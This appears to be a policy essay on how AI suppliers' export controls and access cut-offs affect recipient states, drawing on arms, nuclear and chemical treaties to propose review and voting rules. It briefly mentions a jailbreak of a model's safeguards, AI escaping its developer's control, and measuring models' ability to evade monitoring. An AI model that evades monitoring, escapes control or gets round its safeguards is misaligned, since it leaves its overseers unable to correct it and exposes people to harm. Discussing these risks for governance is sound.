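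These states are all sizeable importers. The figures are much less informative about Fiji or Laos, which import so little that one delivery can greatly change a five-year total. SIPRI also does not count refusals, conditions or higher prices. If Germany turns down a buyer and Russia sells it a similar missile at a higher price, the buyer's import total is the same as if Germany had made the sale.

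## Suppliers and recipients of advanced AI

A government refused arms by one exporter can usually buy similar aircraft or rifles from another, but advanced AI has far fewer sellers. Companies in a handful of states, the AI suppliers, make the most advanced chips, run the largest computing clusters and develop the leading models. Most other states are AI recipients, which depend on access to these companies' chips, computing power and models.

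### Who supplies what

A company builds a leading model by training it for weeks or months on a cluster of many thousands of specialized chips. Training produces the model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its answers. The company can keep the weights on its own computers and sell access over the internet (a hosted model), or publish them so that anyone with enough chips can run a copy (an open-weight model).

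| Layer | Main suppliers | How a supplier can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Machines for making advanced chips | ASML of the Netherlands, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits | Deny an export licence, or stop servicing machines already sold |
| Advanced chips | American designers, led by Nvidia; TSMC of Taiwan makes most of their chips | Deny an export licence |
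| Computing clusters | Mainly American and Chinese companies | Refuse to rent, or close an account |
| Leading hosted models | American companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI | Switch off access |
| Leading open-weight models | Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot | Keep the next version private |

TSMC took about 70 per cent of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in late 2025 and had an even larger share of the most advanced chips. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in the AI clusters it could identify, and China 15 per cent. Researchers at Oxford found specialized AI data centres in only 32 countries. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), American limits on chip sales to China had helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead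 as of October 2026, though Chinese companies were finding ways to narrow the gap.

No state supplies every layer of advanced AI. American companies need Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese factories, and Dutch companies use American models. China wants foreign chips but gives away some of the best open-weight models. A state can therefore be both a supplier and a recipient of AI, as India is of arms.

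A recipient of an open-weight model can run it without relying on a hosting company, but still depends on the companies that make chips. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, or weights, according to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026). At one byte each, they take up 1,600 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so one copy of the model needs at least 12 chips, and serving a whole ministry would take many more.

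### Three tiers of customer

In January 2025, the Biden administration published a framework that sorted buyers of advanced chips into three tiers. The United States and 18 partners could buy almost freely. About two dozen states under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could buy almost none. Every other state could buy up to about 50,000 chips through 2027, unless its government or a trusted company negotiated more.

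None of the 23 states that abstained on the Arms Trade Treaty was in the top tier. Seven (Belarus, China, Cuba, Myanmar, Nicaragua, Russia and Sudan) were in the bottom tier, and the other 16, including India and Indonesia, were in the middle.

The framework also split the European Union, placing ten members in the top tier and 17 in the middle. Two European commissioners protested that the EU was "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". China's commerce ministry said the framework violated international trade rules.

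The Europeans had a good case that this was discriminatory. Spain could buy chips freely and Portugal could not, although both belong to NATO and apply the same EU export rules. American officials reasonably feared that chips would reach China through third countries, but they did not show that more chips leaked through Portugal than through Spain.

The Trump administration withdrew the framework in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. The Commerce Department partly agreed with the buyers' complaint, saying the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status".

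Washington then bargained with customers one at a time. In November 2025 it authorized one company in Saudi Arabia and one in the United Arab Emirates to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to approved customers in China if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. Recipients were rid of the insulting label but no longer had a published rule that they could dispute. Saudi Arabia has the money to do well in such bargaining, as it did with arms, but Laos and Sri Lanka have much less to offer.

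### The cut-off of June 2026

A control on a hosted model can affect what a country is able to do the same day, whereas a control on chips affects what it can build in the coming years. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to suspend access to that model and a second one, Mythos 5, for every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States". Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut off both models for all customers, including Americans.

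India Gazette's *US Govt's export controls on Anthropic tied to safety fix* reports that David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science advisory council, said the administration wanted Anthropic to fix a reported "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls and advises companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

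The European Commission responded that measures against the risks of advanced AI should not discriminate against partners. Henna Virkkunen, one of the two commissioners who had protested in 2025, repeated that protest almost word for word: "Europe represents an economic opportunity, not a security risk." She added that the episode showed why Europe needed technological sovereignty, as Xinhua reported in *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). By the time the leaders of the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, met that week, Euronews was reporting on *Western fears over Trump's AI ‘kill switch’* (2026).

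Indians drew the same conclusion that India and Indonesia had drawn from arms embargoes. Proposals included a fund of $5 billion a year for Indian AI and wider use of open-source models (Stan 2026, *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*). Abhay Karandikar, a member of the Indian government's policy body NITI Aayog, called for self-reliance, especially in hardware and infrastructure (hashmag.gr, *Οι έλεγχοι των εξαγωγών των ΗΠΑ στην τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*). *National Security vs AI Access* (Kapoor 2026) reported, alongside the cut-off, President Emmanuel Macron's statement that France and India were exploring closer cooperation on AI.

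The order treated French and North Korean users alike, so it did not discriminate between recipients. Its weakness was that nationality had little to do with the stated danger. An American could have used the same jailbreak, and no foreign government could have regained access by promising to behave well. Article 7 of the Arms Trade Treaty at least requires an exporter to consider what the particular buyer might do.

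The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to India Gazette's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. He did not mention any role for the governments whose citizens had lost access.

### China's draft controls

Four months later China proposed its own controls. A draft published on 16 October 2026 would ban exports of 14 technologies and restrict exports of 26 more. Of these 40 technologies, 23 concern AI. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a Global Times article, cites Chinese analysts who said that China had once mainly imported technology but now exported it too, and so had to update its list.

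The draft is much more exact than "overriding risk". As 荣 explains, it would restrict a large model's core technology if the model meets any one of three conditions:

- Its computation amounts to at least 10^26 operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's ten most capable.

Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 exceed the parameter limit. But the draft exempts technology that a company has already made public, so the open-weight versions of Kimi and Qwen can still circulate. ERNIE, which Baidu keeps closed, would need permission. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is below the parameter limit and ranks in the top ten, but its weights are public too. For agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves), the thresholds include planning chains of at least 20 steps and coordinating at least 60 agents at once.

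These numbers determine when a company must ask for permission, but a foreign buyer cannot learn from them whether the ministry will grant it. The ranking test is also unstable, since a model would no longer meet it if a competitor's better release pushed that model out of the top ten.

The draft would have little effect on ordinary foreign users because it doesn't cover access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. It mainly restricts transfers of ownership, licences to use intellectual property abroad, and the installation of unpublished restricted models on foreign computers. One case that prompted it was that of Manus, a company that developed an AI agent in China, moved to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Chinese authorities prohibited the sale in April 2026.

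Recipients have more reason to worry about what China may do next. AsiaOne reports that in July Chinese officials discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI whether to restrict foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. Such restrictions would hurt governments that turned to Chinese models because they feared the United States would cut them off.

China described its draft export controls as routine and not directed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*. Within a week of publishing the draft, China's commerce ministry said it "firmly opposes" American sanctions on Chinese AI companies (Beijing Review, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026). The two positions can be consistent if China's controls are narrower than America's. They also suggest that a state's view of suppliers'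 discretion depends on whether that state is the supplier.

### Access and the power to set rules

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said, "Governance is also about ensuring access to all, especially in the Global South." India hosted the next summit a year later. Nearly ninety countries and organizations, including the United States and China, endorsed its declaration, but the measures on access to computing and other AI resources were voluntary. They are weaker than the protection India sought for its arms contracts in 2013, because a supplier could withdraw access without owing anything.

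BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India and China, declared in July 2025 that AI governance should "address the needs of all countries, including those of the Global South", and wanted the United Nations at its centre. The G77, a coalition of more than 130 developing countries, took a similar position in its 2023 Havana declaration, which rejected technological monopolies and objected to dominant states using technology to hold back others' development. Both groups include states that could become suppliers, and neither declaration obliges members to share chips or models.

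In August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a resolution creating two bodies that deal only with non-military AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts serving in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any country. It reviews evidence and may not prescribe policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments and others. The Assembly scheduled its first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027.

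The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. The American delegate called the panel an overreach. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had already told the Security Council that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control".

In 2013 several importers said that suppliers had too much influence over the arms treaty, whereas with AI the largest supplier objected to a body in which most states have an equal vote. But the new bodies give recipients very little power. The panel can tell Fiji how dangerous a model is, and Fiji can complain in the Dialogue about being denied one, but neither body can review the denial.

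### Limits proposed by OpenAI and Anthropic

On 30 November 2026 the two leading American developers each proposed restraints on their own products. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". OpenAI wants developers to show adequate safeguards before they pass each limit. Altman and Brockman also say that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems.

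A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested basing such limits partly on perplexity, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives every correct next piece of text a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of four, and a model that predicts the text better has a lower perplexity. Anyone with access to the model and a test text can calculate it. But someone has to choose the text and keep it out of the training data, and deciding what counts as "adequate safeguards" takes as much judgement as deciding what counts as an "overriding risk".

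Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers legislation. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and slower growth of the most advanced capabilities. He rejects a complete pause, partly because "authoritarian states" might then build powerful AI first. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic also delayed training its next model.

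Under these proposals, the judges would mostly be the developers, the evaluators they let in, and the American government. A recipient of AI would have no obvious way to contest a finding. Amodei's wider plan calls for coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". A critic could fairly describe that combination as suppliers limiting one another while keeping control over their customers.

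The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the plan relies too little on other countries. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead over China is much too short for the United States to do this alone. The group wants a pause in AI research and then an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments made a small start by setting up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. A deal between them might be effective, but other states would still learn its terms afterwards.

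How an AI agreement affects states that are behind depends on the kind of limit it sets. Suppose Northland's best model scores 100 on an agreed scale and improves by 20 points a year, while Eastland's scores 70 and improves by 10.

| Rule | Northland after three years | Eastland after three years | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 160 | 100 | 60 |
| A ceiling of 110 | 110 | 100 | 10 |
| A speed limit of 10 points a year for everyone | 130 | 100 | 30 |

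A ceiling helps Eastland catch up, at least until Eastland reaches 110 and has to satisfy safeguards that Northland's companies probably designed. The speed limit keeps Eastland 30 points behind for as long as the limit lasts.

A state with no AI developers would gain some protection from dangerous systems and more time to prepare, without giving up any product of its own. But better medicines or cheaper software would arrive later. It would also still have to buy access to advanced AI, perhaps from fewer companies if small ones couldn't afford to comply with the rules.

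### Where the comparison with arms fails

An AI agreement could restrict the training of models, whereas the Arms Trade Treaty does not regulate the production of weapons. Limits on training would bind OpenAI and Anthropic long before they bound a company in Indonesia, so it would be much harder to argue that the rules place no burden on suppliers. Recipients could still complain about who gets the models that remain legal.

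AI companies also have more control over their products than arms manufacturers do. An arms manufacturer usually loses control of a tank once it delivers it. A company that hosts a model can monitor how customers use it, change the terms or refuse whole countries without a government order. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies under majority Chinese ownership from its services, wherever they operated. A promise by the American government not to discriminate would therefore protect recipients from refusal by the government but not by the companies.

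When a company publishes a model's weights, by contrast, neither the company nor its government can refuse anyone access. Unlike a missile, a model can be copied, so anyone who downloads it can pass it on. This protects recipients from a later change of policy, but it also prevents the supplier from withdrawing the model from a user who turns out to be planning attacks. The risk assessment therefore has to come before publication.

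A supplier can cut off a hosted model faster than a weapon it has already delivered. When the United States stopped supplying India in 1998, the Indian navy's helicopters kept flying until they needed parts, whereas Fable 5's customers lost access on the day of the order. Access to a hosted model can also return sooner. Egypt waited 17 months for its F-16s, while Anthropic's customers waited less than three weeks. Because access is so easy to restore, suppliers may be more willing to suspend it, so AI recipients could face shorter but more frequent interruptions.

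An arms sale mostly endangers people within reach of the buyer's forces. But someone can use an AI model to attack a hospital's computers on another continent, and an AI system that escaped its developer's control could do harm in countries that had never bought access to it. China's commerce ministry cited AI that writes and alters malicious software by itself as one reason for its controls. Fiji might buy almost no advanced AI and still be harmed by a model that one country sold to another, so it has an interest in strict limits as well as in access. An agreement that only balanced suppliers' interests against buyers' would leave out Fiji's interest in strict limits.

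## How an AI agreement could answer each objection

Most of the objections of 2013 stem from the Arms Trade Treaty letting the seller's government decide whether a transfer goes ahead, with nobody reviewing the decision or sharing its cost. Under an AI agreement, suppliers could keep the power to stop a dangerous transfer at once, while an outside body reviewed their reasons afterwards and the recipient got its money back. Governments have tried most of these measures for nuclear fuel, chemicals, flu vaccines and other goods, with mixed results.

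### Who judges

An agreement could set measurable thresholds for which chips and models need a licence, and leave the measuring to an independent technical body. Indonesia's panel and Nicaragua's measurable criteria would have moved the arms treaty in this direction. The thresholds would settle the clear cases, and the body would publish its findings on the rest, with reasons.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has worked roughly like this for decades. It treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as a "significant quantity", about what a state might need to make a bomb, and plans its inspections to detect the loss of that much. The figure is exact but debatable, since the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kilograms. Before 1991 Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors who visited only the sites it had declared. In March 2003 inspectors with wider powers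 reported no evidence that Iraq had revived the programme. They were right, but the United States invaded two weeks later.

AI developers still disagree about what to measure. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), argues for perplexity and gives OpenAI's own figures. Pachocki wants developers to adopt "common limits" and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70.

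Log-perplexity is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave each correct token (a piece of text), averaged over all tokens. Lower is better. With natural logarithms, a log-perplexity of 0.70 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about one half.

But developers cut text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes its models look closer to any fixed limit. Suppose two models predict the same 500-character passage equally well:

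| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of negative logarithms over the passage | 70 | 70 |
| Tokens in the passage | 100 | 140 |
| Log-perplexity per token | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| The same sum per character | 0.14 | 0.14 |

A limit of 0.68 per token would permit model A and forbid model B, although they are equally good. Setting the limit per character removes that problem.

It doesn't answer the next objection, that perplexity measures only pretraining, the first stage of a model's training. The second stage, reinforcement learning, rewards the model for succeeding at practice tasks. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied to Pachocki that this omission is one of three drawbacks of using perplexity as a limit. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan's evidence is that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text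 better than its o3 but scored 137 on a composite scale of capability, against 149 for o3. A perplexity limit would have stopped the weaker model first. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that GPT-4o was about equal to o3 at prediction but scored only 127.

The other two drawbacks Kaplan describes concern how companies would respond. Companies could make the number worse on purpose, at almost no cost and without weakening the model. They could also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that don't do what people intended.

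Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of gaming a perplexity limit. A model that never produces the letter Z gives probability zero to any text that contains one, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick, but they would have more trouble with a company that changed its training objective for what might be a good technical reason. Larsen and colleagues still support a perplexity limit as a first standard to improve over time, provided a reasonable third party applies it, though Pachocki's proposal doesn't name one.

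A well-chosen number can also go out of date. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since. A drop from 0.70 to 0.68 would take eleven months at the old rate but takes under seven weeks at the new one. OpenAI also measured this on its own private code, so no recipient could repeat the test. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily build a shared test.

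The dispute suggests that a number should trigger an examination, but people who can look at the whole model should reach the verdict. Kaplan would also track capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Recipients would need their own experts on the technical body. A member of the UN's scientific panel said at the first UN dialogue on AI governance, in July 2026, that countries of the global South generally lack the capacity to assess models, audit their safety and set standards, Xinhua reported.

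Thresholds weaken safety because suppliers build just below them. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of chips that could exchange data at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia soon offered China the A800, which exchanged data at 400, and the United States took a year to restrict that chip too. Outside auditors are another risk, since someone who can read a company's training code can also leak it.

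### Equal treatment

A supplier that refused a recipient would have to give it written reasons by a fixed date and record the refusal in a register. A reviewer could then compare the refusal with the supplier's decisions on similar buyers, a comparison that a refused arms buyer cannot make. The register would also need to cover accounts that companies close on their own initiative and applications that officials informally discourage. Otherwise the states that suppliers treat most harshly might not appear in it, as with the EU's embargoed destinations.

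Governments will object that their reasons are secret. The UN has dealt with this problem in one small area. Since 2009, people on the Security Council's sanctions list for al-Qaida (and later Islamic State) have been able to petition an independent ombudsperson, who can see confidential evidence from governments that agree to share it. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove a name takes effect unless the Council members on the sanctions committee unanimously reject it or one of them sends the case to the full Council. Most of the roughly one hundred petitions decided so far have succeeded, which is impressive for a body that reviews the most powerful states' decisions on terrorism. But a case can take most of a year, and the petitioner may never see the evidence.

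Trade law is a less encouraging precedent. China complained to the World Trade Organization about American chip controls in December 2022. The United States answered that the organization could not judge matters of national security, and no panel has ruled on the complaint. A review procedure for AI would therefore have to state explicitly that it covers refusals made on security grounds, since suppliers will give that reason for nearly every refusal.

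Giving reasons also helps smugglers. If Northland tells a buyer that it traced 600 missing chips through a particular freight company, the smugglers will switch to another one. The reviewer should see the whole file and the buyer should see only a summary, so the buyer has to trust the reviewer.

### Who pays

An AI agreement could require suppliers to give 90 days' notice before withdrawing access, refund whatever the recipient had paid for but not received, and compensate it for the cost of switching. In an emergency, a supplier could cut access immediately, but for no more than 14 days unless the technical body agreed to an extension. These protections go further than India's demand that the arms treaty leave importers' claims for cancelled contracts intact.

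An agreement could assign the loss according to who caused the emergency. No foreign customer caused the flaw that led to the 18-day cut-off of Anthropic's models in June 2026. A ministry that paid $1 million a month lost $600,000 worth of service, which the supplier's side would refund under this rule. A recipient whose officials had passed chips to an embargoed state would get back only its unused payments.

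Recipients would also want a reserve, because money alone doesn't keep a hospital's software running. The IAEA owns one for nuclear fuel, a bank of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, enough for one load of a typical large reactor. Donors, including the investor Warren Buffett, paid about $150 million for it. A state that loses its commercial supply can buy from the bank if the agency judges that it meets published conditions, chiefly on inspections. No state is known to have used the bank since it was filled in 2019. That could mean the bank reassures buyers, or that the commercial fuel market never failed them.

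An AI reserve might be a data centre in a neutral country that runs open-weight models for governments that have lost their supplier. If one copy of a large open model needs 12 of Nvidia's H200 chips, a thousand copies would need 12,000 chips, which would cost about $360 million at roughly $30,000 each. Unlike stored uranium, the chips would be out of date within a few years, and the donors would have to pay for new ones.

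If suppliers had to pay compensation, a finance minister might resist a cut-off that the security service wanted. A common fund, paid for by all suppliers, would reduce that pressure on any one government. But it would also mean that a government paid little for a bad refusal, so the fund should cover honest mistakes and bill the supplier for refusals that the reviewer found discriminatory.

### Whose duties and interests

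The Arms Trade Treaty puts no limit on what exporters make for themselves and gives importers no right to buy. Under an AI agreement, suppliers could accept limits on their own most advanced models, with inspectors in their data centres, and recipients could get a defined right of access. Three earlier agreements contained similar promises.

| Agreement | What it promised | What recipients got |
|---|---|---|
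| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), Article IV | A right to peaceful nuclear energy and the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge | Help with medicine, farming and reactors; continued controls on fuel-making technology |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article XI | Free trade in chemicals for peaceful purposes; no restrictions incompatible with the convention | Training and laboratories; continued export controls by a group of suppliers |
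| WHO pandemic influenza framework | A share of vaccines and other benefits in return for sharing viruses | Signed supply contracts and yearly payments from companies |

Article IV is the broadest of the three promises and has caused the most argument. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members decide among themselves what to sell and on what conditions. Many developing countries thought this took back what Article IV had given them. In 2008 the group exempted India, which has never joined the NPT, from its rule against supplying states that do not accept inspections of all their nuclear sites. States that had joined and given up nuclear weapons could reasonably question what they had gained by doing so.

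Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which protects the right to peaceful nuclear energy, worked better where the two sides separated the service from the dangerous technology. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates agreed with the United States not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. It now has four South Korean reactors, which supply about a quarter of its electricity. Iran insisted that Article IV covered enrichment too, and faced decades of sanctions. The equivalent bargain for AI would guarantee access to hosted models while the supplier kept the weights.

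The NPT's duties fell mainly on the states without nuclear weapons, which accepted inspections. The five recognized nuclear powers promised only to negotiate disarmament in good faith. The Chemical Weapons Convention did much better because it bans the weapons for everyone. Any plant that makes more than 200 tonnes a year of certain industrial chemicals is open to inspection, whether it is in Germany or India. By July 2023, states had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, although Syria still used chemical weapons after joining.

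The convention delivered less on trade. The Australia Group, an informal club of mostly Western states, had coordinated controls on chemical exports since 1985. In 1992 its members said they would review these controls, with the aim of removing them for states that fully complied with the convention, but the controls are still in place. The members argue that the controls are compatible with the convention because they stop very few legitimate sales. That may well be true, but the members themselves decide which sales are legitimate.

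The influenza framework promised the least and has the most definite results. It began when Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the WHO around the start of 2007. Indonesia had learned that an Australian company had used one of its samples to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might not be able to afford. Four years later the WHO's members agreed that companies using its network of flu laboratories would together pay $28 million a year, and that vaccine makers would sign contracts to set aside part of their output in a pandemic. The contracts cover roughly a tenth of expected production.

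No flu pandemic has occurred since, so nobody knows whether governments would let the vaccines leave their factories. The framework didn't cover COVID-19, and rich countries bought most of the early doses of those vaccines. But the companies have signed contracts that name quantities, so a breach would be easy to prove. Article IV's "fullest possible exchange" gives no amount to check against.

Indonesia could withhold virus samples that the companies needed. Suppliers want help against chip smuggling from states without AI companies, and some also need those states' electricity, land or minerals for data centres. Such a state could offer to let inspectors count chips on its territory in return for a fixed share of a supplier's hosted computing, at the price that the supplier's own citizens pay.

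Limits on suppliers need intrusive inspection. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that an international inspection agency would probably be necessary eventually, but that stopping superintelligence altogether would take "something like a global surveillance regime". *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that while training depended mainly on scale, regulators could track the scarce chips and energy a company used and roughly predict what its next model could do. As more of the improvement comes from other methods, inspectors will have to look at how companies use their chips as well as how many they have.

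### Who decides

Recipients would want seats on the body that changes the rules. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives each region a quota of seats on its 41-member Executive Council and reserves some of each region's seats for the states with the largest chemical industries. The council can decide matters of substance by a two-thirds vote.

A better model for voting is the Montreal Protocol of 1987 on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Since an amendment of 1990, its parties can tighten limits on these chemicals by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others. Suppose an AI agreement had 5 suppliers and 95 recipients:

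| Voting rule | Needed to pass a change | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | No objection from any of the 100 | Any one state |
| Simple majority | 51 of 100 | Any 50 states; the suppliers cannot block it alone |
| Montreal rule | 67 of 100, with at least 3 suppliers and 48 recipients | 3 suppliers, 48 recipients, or any 34 states |

The Montreal rule protects each side from the other without giving any single state a veto. The protocol's parties have always reached consensus on such changes, perhaps because they knew a vote was possible. With AI, however, three smaller suppliers could outvote the United States and China, and an agreement that those two rejected would achieve very little.

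Cuba complained in 2013 that the Arms Trade Treaty could take effect without the main sellers. The Montreal Protocol required ratification by eleven states that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption of the ozone-depleting chemicals it covered, and it took effect 15 months after its adoption. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had a similar rule and took seven years. After the United States rejected it, the protocol could not take effect without Russia, which used the delay to get European support for its entry into the World Trade Organization.

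The United States has about three quarters of the computing power in known AI clusters and China has 15 per cent. Any rule requiring ratification by states with more than 25 per cent of that power would therefore give the United States a veto, and a threshold above 85 per cent would give China one too. A deadline would limit the effect of a veto. If the main suppliers had not joined within, say, two years, the states that had ratified could start among themselves with the parts that don't depend on those suppliers, such as the reserve and the register.

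Shared decisions are slower. In March 2018 attackers poisoned a former Russian spy in England with a Novichok nerve agent that the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of chemicals did not name. The parties agreed to add that family of poisons in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. AI thresholds might need to change several times in that period. The technical body could revise them itself, and each change would stand unless the members voted it down within a month. The convention has a similar rule for surprise inspections, which go ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop them, but no state has ever requested such an inspection.

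### One refusal under two rules

Southland, which makes no advanced AI, has ordered 20,000 chips from Northland. It has also paid $36 million for a year's access to a hosted model, which its hospitals and tax office use. Four months into the year, Northland's intelligence service reports that a company in Southland has resold 600 earlier chips to an embargoed state.

Under a rule modelled on Article 7, Northland's ministry finds an "overriding risk", refuses the chips and shuts off the model the same day. It cites security and gives no details. Southland can ask for consultations, but arbitration needs Northland's consent. Depending on the contract, Southland may lose $24 million of unused access, and it spends another $5 million moving its hospitals to a different model.

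Under the revised design, Northland still stops everything on the first day. Two days later it sends its full file to the reviewer, and within a week Southland learns from a summary that chips from one shipment went to an embargoed state. Meanwhile the hospitals use an older model below the danger threshold.

The technical body lets the suspension run past 14 days while the reviewer studies the file. After 30 days the reviewer restores access to the hosted model. The model runs on chips that never left Northland, so the resale was no reason to cut off access. Northland refunds $3 million for the lost month. The order for new chips stays blocked because the resale is directly relevant to it.

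After 120 days, the reviewer rules on the chips. By then, Southland has prosecuted the company and accepted devices that report each chip's location. The register shows that Northland kept supplying an ally on exactly those terms after a similar leak. Northland must therefore offer Southland the same terms or pay the extra cost of buying elsewhere.

| | Rule modelled on Article 7 | Revised design |
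|---|---|---|
| Time | Immediate, with no end date | Immediate; model back after 30 days, decision on chips after 120 |
| Reasons | "Security" | A summary for Southland, the full file for the reviewer |
| Remedy | Whatever the contract provides | Refund, then equal terms or compensation |
| Risk to others | No further chips or access from Northland | An older model in use for a month; then chips under location checks; some exposure of intelligence |

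Suspension is equally fast under both rules, so the revised design adds little danger in the first days. It adds more later, because reviewers make mistakes. Suppose that of 100 refusals, 60 prevent a real danger and 40 do not. A good reviewer might restore access in 30 of the 40 and, by mistake, in 3 of the 60. That seems acceptable for software that processes tax returns, but not for a model that could help someone make a pathogen, because the 3 mistakes could kill more people than the 30 correct decisions helped.

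The remedy should therefore depend on how dangerous the technology is. For most chips and models, the reviewer could order the supplier to offer equal terms. For the most dangerous class, the reviewer could award money and issue a public finding, but could never order access. Recipients would still depend on the supplier's judgement for the most powerful systems, though a supplier that misused that judgement would have to pay and would suffer some damage to its reputation.

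### Objections to the design

Appeals may be too slow to matter. Anthropic's customers regained access to their models after 18 days, before the reviewer in the example had decided anything. An interim ruling within a week would help, but only where the facts were simple. The procedure would do more for recipients facing long exclusions, such as a two-year chip quota. It might also discourage some short exclusions, because the supplier would have to explain them.

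A more serious worry is that guaranteed access spreads dangerous capability. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States. Canada could not take the plutonium back. A hosted model is safer in this respect because the supplier can switch it off. But customers can copy part of its ability by training their own models on its answers, and they keep those copies after the supplier cuts them off. A right of access would therefore need limits on bulk use that the supplier could enforce without waiting for a reviewer.

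A broad agreement may also come too late. The Arms Trade Treaty took eight years from the first resolution to its entry into force. Eight years ago, OpenAI had just released the first GPT. UN experts warned in July that time to control AI was running out, according to Euronews' *Window to control AI is narrowing as UN warns of growing inequality* (2026). If the danger is a few years away, the United States and China would do better to agree on limits first and bring in other countries afterwards.

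The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that promises left for later may not be kept. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of it, other states obtained the promises on peaceful energy and disarmament, and the disarmament promise is still unfulfilled. Those states' one effective source of leverage was the treaty's first term of 25 years, which meant that the parties had to decide in 1995 whether to extend it. Before agreeing to make it permanent, the states without nuclear weapons obtained a commitment to finish a test ban treaty by 1996, and negotiators met that date. A quick agreement between the AI suppliers could likewise expire after three years unless a majority of recipients voted to renew it. The suppliers would get their limits now and have a reason to deliver access before the vote. If they didn't deliver it, though, the recipients could punish them only by ending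 limits that also protected the recipients.

### Recent proposals

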